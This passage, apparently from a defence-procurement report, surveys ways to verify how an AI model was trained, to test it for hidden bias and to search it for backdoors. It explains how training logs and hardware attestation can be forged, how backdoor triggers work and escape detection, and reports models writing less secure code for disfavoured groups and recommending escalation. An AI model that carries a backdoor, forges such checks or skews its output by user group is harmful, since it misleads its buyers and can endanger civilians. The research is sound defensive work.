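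Training is harder to control, particularly if the two teams have different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. A checker with a different chip then follows the recorded decisions. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia processor, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The force would still have to pay for a second training run.

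*Verde* (2025), by Arun and colleagues, uses several trainers and a referee with little computing power. If two trainers report different results, the referee compares their records at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. If each step uses 64 images, one pass over the 200,000 images takes 3,125 steps, and the referee can find the first disputed step in at most 12 comparisons. The referee then recalculates only the operation on which the trainers differ. This works if at least one trainer is honest, but the force has to pay every trainer.

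Repeating the run is realistic for the vehicle detector because fine-tuning on 200,000 images is a modest job. Repeating the base model's training would be much more expensive, and impossible without the publisher's data. An exact match would therefore rule out undisclosed data only during fine-tuning. It would not show that the disclosed data was sound, because a faithful repeat also reproduces any backdoor in the labels.

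### Checking a sample of the training log

Proof-of-learning is a cheaper alternative, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, with a record of the examples it used between them. The checker takes a few saved points, repeats the $k$ steps that follow each one, and accepts the log if

$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

Here $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's saved version of the weights, $W'_{t+k}$ is the checker's version, and $\delta$ is a tolerance for rounding differences. The original experiments used small image models, the larger with about 24 million parameters.

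The checking can be quick, but storing saved copies of a model can take a lot of space. At four bytes per parameter, 100 copies of a 24-million-parameter model take about 10 gigabytes. The same number of copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 28 terabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training from each one.

The tolerance also gives a trainer room to cheat. Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) that someone who already had the final weights could construct a false training history that passed the check, with less work than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including some of the original proposers, found forgeries that took less computation and worked more generally. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a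 better theoretical understanding of how training works. A buyer shouldn't rely on proof-of-learning alone when the supplier has a motive to lie.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger version, proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). It uses the fact that models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, let $M(d, W)$ be the average loss on unseen examples minus the loss on $d$. The checker calculates how much this changes between two saved points:

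$$\Delta_i(d) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

If the trainer used $d$ between those points, $\Delta_i(d)$ should usually be positive. A trainer who substituted other data would find it hard to fake this pattern throughout the log. The trainer must also commit in advance to the random number that sets the order of the examples. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection that a list of components can't show whether an attacker chose that order.

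The researchers' checks caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research. Their main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, so the method has no comparable record on today's largest models. The checks need much less computing than repeating the training, but the trainer has to show the checker its full dataset and code, which many companies would refuse to do.

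For a defence buyer, the main weakness of these methods is that they can miss small additions to the training data. Suppose the contractor saves 100 checkpoints during training and adds undisclosed images in only one of the intervals between them. A checker who reruns ten intervals at random has a 90% chance of missing that one. Even if the checker reruns the right interval, the effect of a few images may fall within the tolerance. These methods are better suited to catching a supplier that misstates its main source of data than one that hides a few hundred poisoned examples.

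### Cryptographic proofs

A supplier can in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the declared training procedure without revealing its data. The supplier first publishes something like a hash of the dataset to commit to that data. It then produces a mathematical proof that the stated calculations on that data give the stated weights. The buyer checks the proof rather than the data, which would address the trade secret objection that companies raised with the US Army.

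The buyer's work is small and the supplier's is very large. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested an image model with 10 million parameters, training on 16 images at a time. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training had lasted. But the supplier needed about 15 minutes of extra calculation for every training step. One pass over the invented force's 200,000 images would take 12,500 such steps, or

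$$12{,}500 \times 15 \text{ minutes} \approx 130 \text{ days}$$

Other designs are much faster. Sun and colleagues reported that *zkDL* (2024) took under a second per step on an eight-layer network of the same size, processing 64 examples at a time. At that rate, one pass would take less than an hour. The two results come from different networks, hardware and kinds of proof, so the comparison mainly suggests that proving times are still uncertain.

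*zkLoRA* (2025), by Liao and colleagues, applied the idea to LoRA fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. These models are far larger than 10 million parameters, but LoRA trains only a small addition to the original weights, and the proof doesn't cover the base model's training. A related method, *zkLLM* (2024) by Sun, Li and Zhang, helps with hosted models, where the buyer has no file to check. It proved that an answer had come from a particular model of 13 billion parameters. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, which is too slow for every question but might do for occasional checks that the supplier hasn't switched models.

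These proofs generally replace ordinary arithmetic with whole-number calculations, so a developer may have to adapt its training program to use them. They also confirm only that the supplier trained on the dataset it committed to, not that the data is correct. If that dataset contains 300 wrong labels, the proof will still be valid.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can produce a signed record of the program they are running. The processor runs the program in a protected area of memory that other software on the machine can't read or change. It calculates a hash of the program and signs that hash with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The force compares the hash with that of a training program its engineers have reviewed. If that program also records the hash of every file it reads, the force has evidence of exactly which data the contractor used.

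*Atlas* (2025), a prototype by Spoczynski and colleagues, combines this method with signed pipeline records and a public log. This partly solves the main problem with SLSA, because the force relies less on the platform's operator to report truthfully.

Confidential computing slows some jobs much more than others. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), tested running language models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that protection usually slowed them by less than 7%. Training across several processors can be much slower because they constantly exchange data, which the system must encrypt. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found an average slowdown of about eight times with four processors ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area). Nvidia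 claims that its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly full speed with protection on. Running a small fine-tuning job on one processor could also avoid most of the slowdown.

The greater weakness is physical access. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* demonstrated an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret signing keys from current Intel systems, and showed that Nvidia's attestation can also be undermined. Someone with such a key can sign a convincing record for a run that never took place in protected memory. The attack requires hands-on access to the machine, and chipmakers generally exclude such attacks from the protection they promise.

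A cloud customer worried about remote hackers may find that exclusion acceptable. In the invented case, however, the contractor whose honesty the force wants to check owns the training machine. The force would do better to have the contractor train on a machine in the force's building, or in the data centre of a third party with no interest in the result.

### Which method supports which claim

For the vehicle detector, the force can reasonably demand a safetensors file, a signature and signed records of each step, since these take little effort to provide. If the force needs to rule out undisclosed fine-tuning data, it should probably repeat the fine-tuning run before considering cryptographic proofs, because the run is small and the force is entitled to see the data. The table shows how much each method would let the force verify.

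| Claim | Methods that support it | What the force still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Hash; signature | The hash or public key it compares against |
| This party released it | Signature checked against the expected identity; signing log | The signer's control of its key or account |
| These data were used | Signed pipeline records; proof-of-training-data; repeated training; cryptographic proof; hardware attestation | For pipeline records, the platform that signed them; for hardware attestation, the chip and whoever can touch it |
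| Nothing else was used | Exact repeat of the whole run; cryptographic proof of every step; hardware attestation of a reviewed program | The base model's earlier training, unless the proof also covers it |
| The data were clean | None of these methods | The people who collected and labelled the data, and the screening before training |

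## Testing for hidden bias

The force has to test its vehicle detector for hidden bias, because signed records of the data and base model used to build it don't show whether it is much worse at some tasks than its overall score suggests. To know where to look, the force needs some idea of how such bias can arise.

### Four sources and their traces

The simplest source of hidden bias is a gap in coverage, such as a shortage of snow images. Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, perhaps because the instructions told workers to mark every lorry with a canvas cover as military. A model can inherit preferences from its base model, or from a teacher model in distillation. The original developer may have chosen those preferences, or they may come from the text it happened to collect. Finally, somebody can plant a bias on purpose.

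| Source | Trace in the provenance record | Trace in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | Low counts for a month, place or vehicle type | Many errors in that condition, and fewer after retraining with suitable images |
| Skewed labels | Disputed labels that share a worker, a firm or an instruction | Errors in one direction, visible only if someone else labelled the test images |
| Inherited preference | A base model or teacher with known preferences, or a blank under lineage | The parent model gives similar answers to the same inputs |
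| Planted bias | Perhaps an unexplained change or contributor, often nothing | Can look like any of the others |

An insider who wanted the detector to fail in winter could delete the winter images, and tests would then show a gap that looked ordinary. The append-only ledger would show that the images had once been in the dataset and who removed them. Group tests will miss a planted skew that appears only with an unknown trigger, so detecting it requires other methods.

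Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide the sources of bias differently, into society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Testing the model file alone cannot reveal bias in use. A detector that works well over European farmland may be badly skewed over a desert city, so the force needs to repeat its tests when it moves the system somewhere new.

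### Consequences for civilians

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* deals with AI that helps to choose targets. Bruun and Bo (2025) summarise its findings in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* and describe two ways bias can harm civilians.

Hidden bias can cause a system to mistake civilians for a threat. Its developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers in the area also use them heavily. Or the system might classify any group of armed men as a target in a region where people carry rifles for hunting or at festivals. The risk is greatest with fighters who wear no uniform, because developers must rely on assumptions about how an enemy behaves. People made such assumptions long before AI. SIPRI (2024) cites research on forces that presumed men of a certain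 age in a certain place were lawful targets.

In the other, the system doesn't detect civilians at all. If few people in the training data use wheelchairs, a system that estimates how many civilians are near a target may leave wheelchair users out of the count.

Bruun and Bo connect these errors to three principles of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires forces to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. A force that relies on crude target profiles without doing everything feasible to verify them risks violating distinction and precautions. If its system overlooks part of the population, the force will judge proportionality using a wrong estimate of civilian harm.

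The report concludes that reducing bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice, but leaves the details of that duty to states and experts. It is unclear whether the law's ban on discrimination by race, religion or sex applies to choosing targets, or only to the treatment of people already in a force's power. The report draws on expert interviews and a workshop, and its examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate how harm could occur but don't measure how often it does.

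Making training data more representative can also mean more surveillance, because a force has to collect more information about a local population to cover it better. Bruun and Bo therefore put equal weight on human judgement. With a system that only recommends targets, they want several layers of checking before anyone acts. With a weapon that attacks on its own, nobody may be able to check its output in time, so they would limit its use to situations such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

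### Setting a limit for each group

For the vehicle detector, the force could work as follows:

1. List the conditions and groups that matter to the mission, including the civilian vehicles likely to be present.
2. Set an error limit for each, before seeing any results.
3. Collect test images that the contractor has never had, and have someone other than its labelling firm label them.
4. Score each group separately.
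5. Change one feature of an image at a time and compare the results.

Suppose the force tests the detector on 10,000 images. It gets 96% of 9,500 ordinary images right, but only 70% of 500 images of the desert at dusk. The overall accuracy is

$$\frac{9{,}500 \times 0.96 + 500 \times 0.70}{10{,}000} = \frac{9{,}120 + 350}{10{,}000} = 94.7\%$$

Even if the model had got every desert-dusk image wrong, the overall score would still have been 91.2%.

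The 70% is an estimate from a sample, and another 500 images would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500}} \approx 0.040$$

The detector's true accuracy at desert dusk is therefore probably between 66% and 74%. If the force requires at least 90%, the detector has clearly failed, but the test is too small to show whether it meets a 72% requirement. Halving the margin to 2 points takes four times as many images, or 2,000. With only 50 images, the margin would be about 13 points. The formula assumes that the images are independent, so 500 frames from a single flight would give a much less certain result than 500 from different flights.

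The force also has to measure each kind of error separately. Suppose 300 of the desert-dusk images show military vehicles and 200 show civilian lorries. The model's 150 mistakes could be 30 military vehicles classified as civilian and 120 lorries classified as military. It would then be wrong about 10% of the military vehicles and 60% of the lorries, and both figures matter more than the overall accuracy of 70%.

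Testing a detector against a strict error limit takes many images. If the detector makes no mistakes on $n$ lorries, the force can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about $3/n$, by the same reasoning as for inspecting training data. To show that the detector meets a 1% limit, the force would need to test it on about 300 lorries without a mistake, so 200 are too few.

Testing every combination would be impractical. Six vehicle types, four seasons, three times of day and three kinds of terrain make 216 groups, which would need 108,000 test images at 500 each. But a model may cope with dusk and desert separately and fail when they occur together, so the force still has to test some combinations. It has to choose those that its crews will meet or where a mistake would do the most harm. It should also use new images to retest any group that fails narrowly, because among many groups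 a few will look weak by chance.

### Changing one feature at a time

The group scores show that the detector performs poorly on desert images taken at dusk, but they don't show the cause. Those images may also come from a different camera or show older lorries, and either difference could explain the low scores. In a paired-input test, the force changes only the feature it suspects. For example, it could use graphics software to generate 500 desert scenes twice, once at noon and once at dusk, with the same vehicles in the same positions.

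Only the pairs with different results are informative. Suppose the detector is right only at noon in 90 pairs and only at dusk in 20. If the light made no difference, those 110 pairs should split about evenly. The standard test gives

$$z = \frac{90 - 20}{\sqrt{90 + 20}} \approx 6.7$$

A value this high would almost never occur by chance, so the light is very probably part of the cause. The force should also try a change that ought not to matter, such as moving the vehicle slightly, and see how often the detector's answer changes. Synthetic dusk may not look much like real dusk, so the result is worth confirming with real photographs of the same vehicle at both times of day.

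The same method works for language models, where the tester changes a word, a country or the language of the question.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a good example of a paired-input test. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested R1, an openly available model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

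Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Some versions added details irrelevant to the code's security, such as that it was for a financial institution, or for one in Taiwan. They sent each model all 6,050 prompts five times, for 30,250 answers per model. A language model then graded each answer for security on a scale from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the automatic grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

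Without added context, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task.

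Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 points, even if all the answers are independent. With 121 versions, about six would differ from the baseline at the usual 5% level by chance. CrowdStrike's case is stronger than the Tibet figure alone because it had reason to suspect most of the topics with worse results in advance. A force that copies the design should remove words naming these topics from the code before grading it, in case the grader also reacts to them.

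CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same skew, often more strongly. Comparing weights would correctly trace this model to Llama but miss its link to DeepSeek. A buyer would know that the tests for R1 were relevant only if the supplier had recorded the model's lineage honestly.

### Chinese and American models on political questions

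CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. That ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one dataset V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

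In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, whose later model Cursor used for Composer 2. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include a test of political narratives. The published DeepSeek results cover capability and cost, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards.

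Other groups have tested newer models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked more than two dozen models hundreds of political questions. The models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. He scored each answer from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), and counted mixed answers as zero.

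The results only partly follow a model's country of origin. A smaller GLM-5.3 model answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese positions. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. A 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which Ozerov cites, found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. An English-only test could therefore miss much of the bias that a defence analyst working with Chinese sources would encounter.

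Context and format also affected the answers. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. Chinese models also became less favourable, on the whole, when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. When the models had to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. A force should therefore test with the system prompt, language and tools its staff will use.

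Counting only refusals would miss much of the bias. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, also used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks. *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (Jarvis AI, 2026) reports a similar mixture of refusals and propaganda in tests by the German company Aleph Alpha. The company tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41% of the answers balanced.

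Buyers may encounter these models without knowing it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen at over 3 billion and names Airbnb and Uber among its users. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen were less favourable to China, but the original bias could still appear. Realtid's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* reports that the San Francisco laboratory CTGT tested distillation by training a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that the new model could inherit DeepSeek's censorship, though not always in full.

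### Advice on the use of force

A staff officer might ask a chatbot to compare responses to a border crisis, a question with no correct answer to score against. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) measured models' preferences instead in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions.

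In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must choose between accepting the existing border and surging troops into the disputed area. Other scenarios add a middle option, such as a threat of force. The seven models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. The published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3.

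Qwen2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Gemini and the smaller Llama were about as escalatory as Qwen2, and more so than DeepSeek, although the article presents escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models. The larger Llama, from the same developer, tended to reduce conflict, so the developer's name is a poor guide to what a model will recommend.

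CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia. This difference doesn't clearly favour either group, since advice to escalate could help a country or lead it into a disastrous war. The comparison also isn't a clean paired test. The border scenario set the United States against Mexico and China against Russia, so the opponent changed along with the country receiving the advice. Some of the difference might reflect real differences in power and alliances. CrowdStrike's coding tasks avoid that problem, because a user in Tibet needs code as secure as anyone else's.

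A follow-up study by the same researchers tested seven US and Chinese models on nuclear decisions. CSIS reports that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and that DeepSeek and Qwen threatened nuclear use about 20% of the time. Both also recommended acquiring nuclear weapons more often than models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The figures are worrying, but the CSIS article doesn't name the exact versions, and the team had only submitted the study to a conference when the article was published.

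Earlier research on escalation used simulated crises, in which models respond to a series of events or to each other. Jensen and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In some simulations models escalated unpredictably, even to nuclear use, while another study found that AI didn't necessarily lead to escalation. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change the model's recommendation. A force running a paired test should therefore put each question in several wordings, or it may mistake sensitivity to wording for a preference between countries. It also needs to test its own model, because all eight models in the CSIS benchmark date from 2024 and their scores are of little use for judging the models on military networks today.

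### Whether a difference shows intent

A paired test can show that a feature affects a model's answers, but not that anyone intended the effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have given it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question.

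The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board. In the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, readily wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The outputs alone could suggest deference to authoritarian rulers, but Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, gives two other explanations. The refusals may be a safety measure to protect users in countries where such a flyer could put them in prison, or companies may not have paid enough attention to the problem.

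Models can also pick up preferences from the text available for training. Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* summarises an argument that state-controlled media in the training data push all language models towards more favourable portrayals of the states that control those media. Such a state may well intend this effect even though the model's developer doesn't.

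Documents can help researchers choose between explanations that fit a model's behaviour equally well. China's rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Realtid cites a 2024 report that developers must prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for their models to refuse. This is good evidence that Chinese developers intend their models to refuse some political questions. No comparable document covers insecure code. If DeepSeek published its training data and instructions, researchers could look for examples that linked these groups with bad code.

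Suppose the detector in the invented case reports one type of civilian lorry as military, and the force traces the wrong labels to one worker. If the written instructions told everyone to label that lorry as military, and the other workers followed them, the fault is almost certainly in the instructions. If the worker labelled every other vehicle correctly and broke the instructions only for that lorry, deliberate sabotage becomes much more likely, though a misunderstanding is still possible.

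A supplier may falsify its records, withhold them or keep none. The force can still reject a model that exceeds its error limit without establishing the supplier's intent, but it must establish intent before deciding whether to trust that supplier again.

### Disagreement over what "unbiased" means

The standard for the vehicle detector is fairly clear, because a lorry is either military or civilian and the force can set a limit for each kind of mistake. Researchers who test language models use conflicting standards.

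CAISI's first evaluation used truth as its standard, counting narratives that were inaccurate or misleading. This works for factual questions if people trust whoever decides what is true. CAISI is part of a government that calls China an adversary, and the commerce secretary said in the press release about the evaluation that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be right, but other governments may want to see the questions and marking rules before relying on the results.

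Aleph Alpha looked for balanced answers. Balance seems right when informed people disagree about values, but giving equal space to a true claim and a false one would be misleading. Ozerov states that he judged what was favourable to China from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. His scale therefore doesn't identify an unbiased model. A score of −1 would only mean that every answer was unfavourable to China, which a Chinese regulator could regard as bias against the state.

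Others look for consistency, so they expect a model that will write a flyer about Trump to write one about Xi too, whatever its opinion of either. But the two requests may carry different risks for the person who makes them. Jensen and colleagues instead recommend fine-tuning models to fit an institution's objectives, since their test questions have no correct answers. A defence ministry may find this attractive, but a model that always agrees with the ministry's doctrine would be less useful for finding flaws in it.

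A buyer could set different standards for different kinds of output. It could require secure code whoever the user is, accurate answers to factual questions in every language its analysts use, and a written explanation of any difference in advice between countries. If the contract specifies only an "unbiased" model, the supplier can choose how to test for bias. The same word appears in the debate over DoD's October 2026 contract language.

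## Searching a finished model for backdoors

Group scores and paired tests can reveal a bias only if the tester has thought of the feature that causes it, but a backdoor's trigger can be anything the attacker chose. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, calls backdoors "trojans". IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Tests will not reveal this backdoor unless at least one test image shows the patch.

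Testers can't try every possible trigger either. One trigger that researchers often use is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which a language model may read as five tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token sequences is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about a billion years. For the vehicle detector, a patch of just 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, which is far more. Testers therefore look for indirect signs of a backdoor, most of which they can see only if they have the model file.

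### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can work backwards from a wrong answer to an input that produces it. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, is the best-known version of this method for images. For the invented force it would go roughly like this:

1. Take some clean images of other vehicles and choose a wrong answer, such as "civilian lorry".
2. Lay the same faint, random patch over every image.
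3. Adjust the patch slightly in the direction that makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.
4. Penalise large patches, so that the patch shrinks to what is needed.
5. Repeat for every other answer, and compare the sizes of the patches.

In step 3 the tester uses the same calculation as in training, but changes the patch and leaves the weights alone. The tester is looking for

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert$$

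Here $x_i$ is a clean image, $f$ is the model, $t$ is the wrong answer and $\ell$ is the loss. $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, $m$ sets where and how strongly the patch covers the image, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size. A big enough patch will fool almost any model, so the warning sign is one answer that needs a much smaller patch than the rest. If most answers need a patch covering 8% of the image but "civilian lorry" needs only 0.5%, the force should look more closely at that answer.

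The optimisation can also find patterns that nobody planted. *DISTIL* (2025) warns that existing methods often raise false alarms because they confuse real triggers with adversarial noise, meaning pixel patterns that happen to fool a clean model. The vehicle detector does object detection, which the paper describes as a harder case because objects can be anywhere in the image and the model gives several answers at once.

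People can't always recognise a reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers by choosing from eight options. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one entry, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish patch, 45% a green star and only 5% a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. A blue diamond is probably about as easy to recognise as a green star.

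Language models are even harder to search than image classifiers, because a tester can't change a word slightly the way they can change a pixel's colour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues also point out that a classifier has a short list of possible answers, whereas the number of possible replies from a language model grows exponentially with their length. The tester therefore doesn't know which wrong answer to work back from.

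### Weights, activations and trusted relatives

A tester can also train a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights. The tester collects many models of the same design, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and trains the classifier on statistics of their weights. Checking a new model is then quick and needs no input images. But the force would first have to build a large set of models for training the classifier, and the backdoors it planted in them might not resemble a real attacker's.

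Testers can also read a model's activations, the values its hidden units produce while it processes an input. A simple way to do this is a linear probe. The tester averages the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor ($\mu_1$) and for those that don't ($\mu_0$), and scores a new input with activations $h$ by

$$s = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot h$$

A high score means that the input resembles the triggered ones. Reese and colleagues report tests of such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The results are given as ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random bad case than to a random good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average for the best layer was 0.998 when the planted reply came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

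The testers needed the triggers to train these probes, so the scores measure how well a probe recognises a known backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that other researchers built probes without the trigger, using generic pairs of contrasting examples, and still scored above 0.99 on controlled models. Such a probe could alert the force when an enemy uses a trigger in the field, but it can't identify the trigger beforehand.

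Finally, the tester can compare the model with a related model that is trusted. If none exists, the tester can make one by distillation. Reese and colleagues describe a method that distils several student models from the original and compares them with it statistically. Backdoored originals differ from their students, presumably because the students don't learn the response to the trigger from clean examples. The force could also compare its detector with the published base model, but a backdoor already in the base model would probably be in both.

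| Method | What the tester needs | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights, and usually clean examples | Rarely possible |
| Classifying by weights | Weights, and many reference models | Impossible |
| Reading activations | Internal values as the model runs, and labelled examples | Only if the supplier gives access |
| Comparing with a relative | Both models' weights, or their answers | Answers only |

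With a hosted model, the force can still check individual inputs. STRIP, an older method for images, blends a suspicious image with several ordinary ones and tests whether the model's answer varies. The answers should vary for a normal image, while a strong trigger may produce the same answer every time. The force would have to repeat the test for every image it wanted to check, and would learn nothing about a trigger that never appeared.

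### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA's TrojAI programme is the largest public test of these methods. It started in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026. In each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds included object detectors, malware detectors and language models.

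Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was faster, but worked best on small models with a good reference set. Detectors tended to be specific to the round they were built for. They handled changes in model design fairly well, but small changes in how the evaluators had trained the models, such as the learning rate or number of passes through the data, could disrupt them. Image methods usually needed substantial reworking before they could be used on text.

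The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete, although the four best detectors in the language-model round of April 2024 all scored a perfect 1.0. That round accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, with fixed triggers and fixed replies. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly chance.

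Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker, because a system that meets the trigger many times has to fail only once, as Hu and colleagues argued about poisoned agents.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model has learned by itself. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Detectors often flag such models, which is a false alarm if the aim is to find planted faults. But an enemy who discovered the shortcut could use it like a trigger, so the force has reason to fix it anyway.

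TrojAI didn't cover AI agents, reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results provide little direct evidence about the largest chatbots on military networks.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026 (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to find backdoor triggers without trying every possible one. It reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them and can be made to repeat those examples. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the output and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

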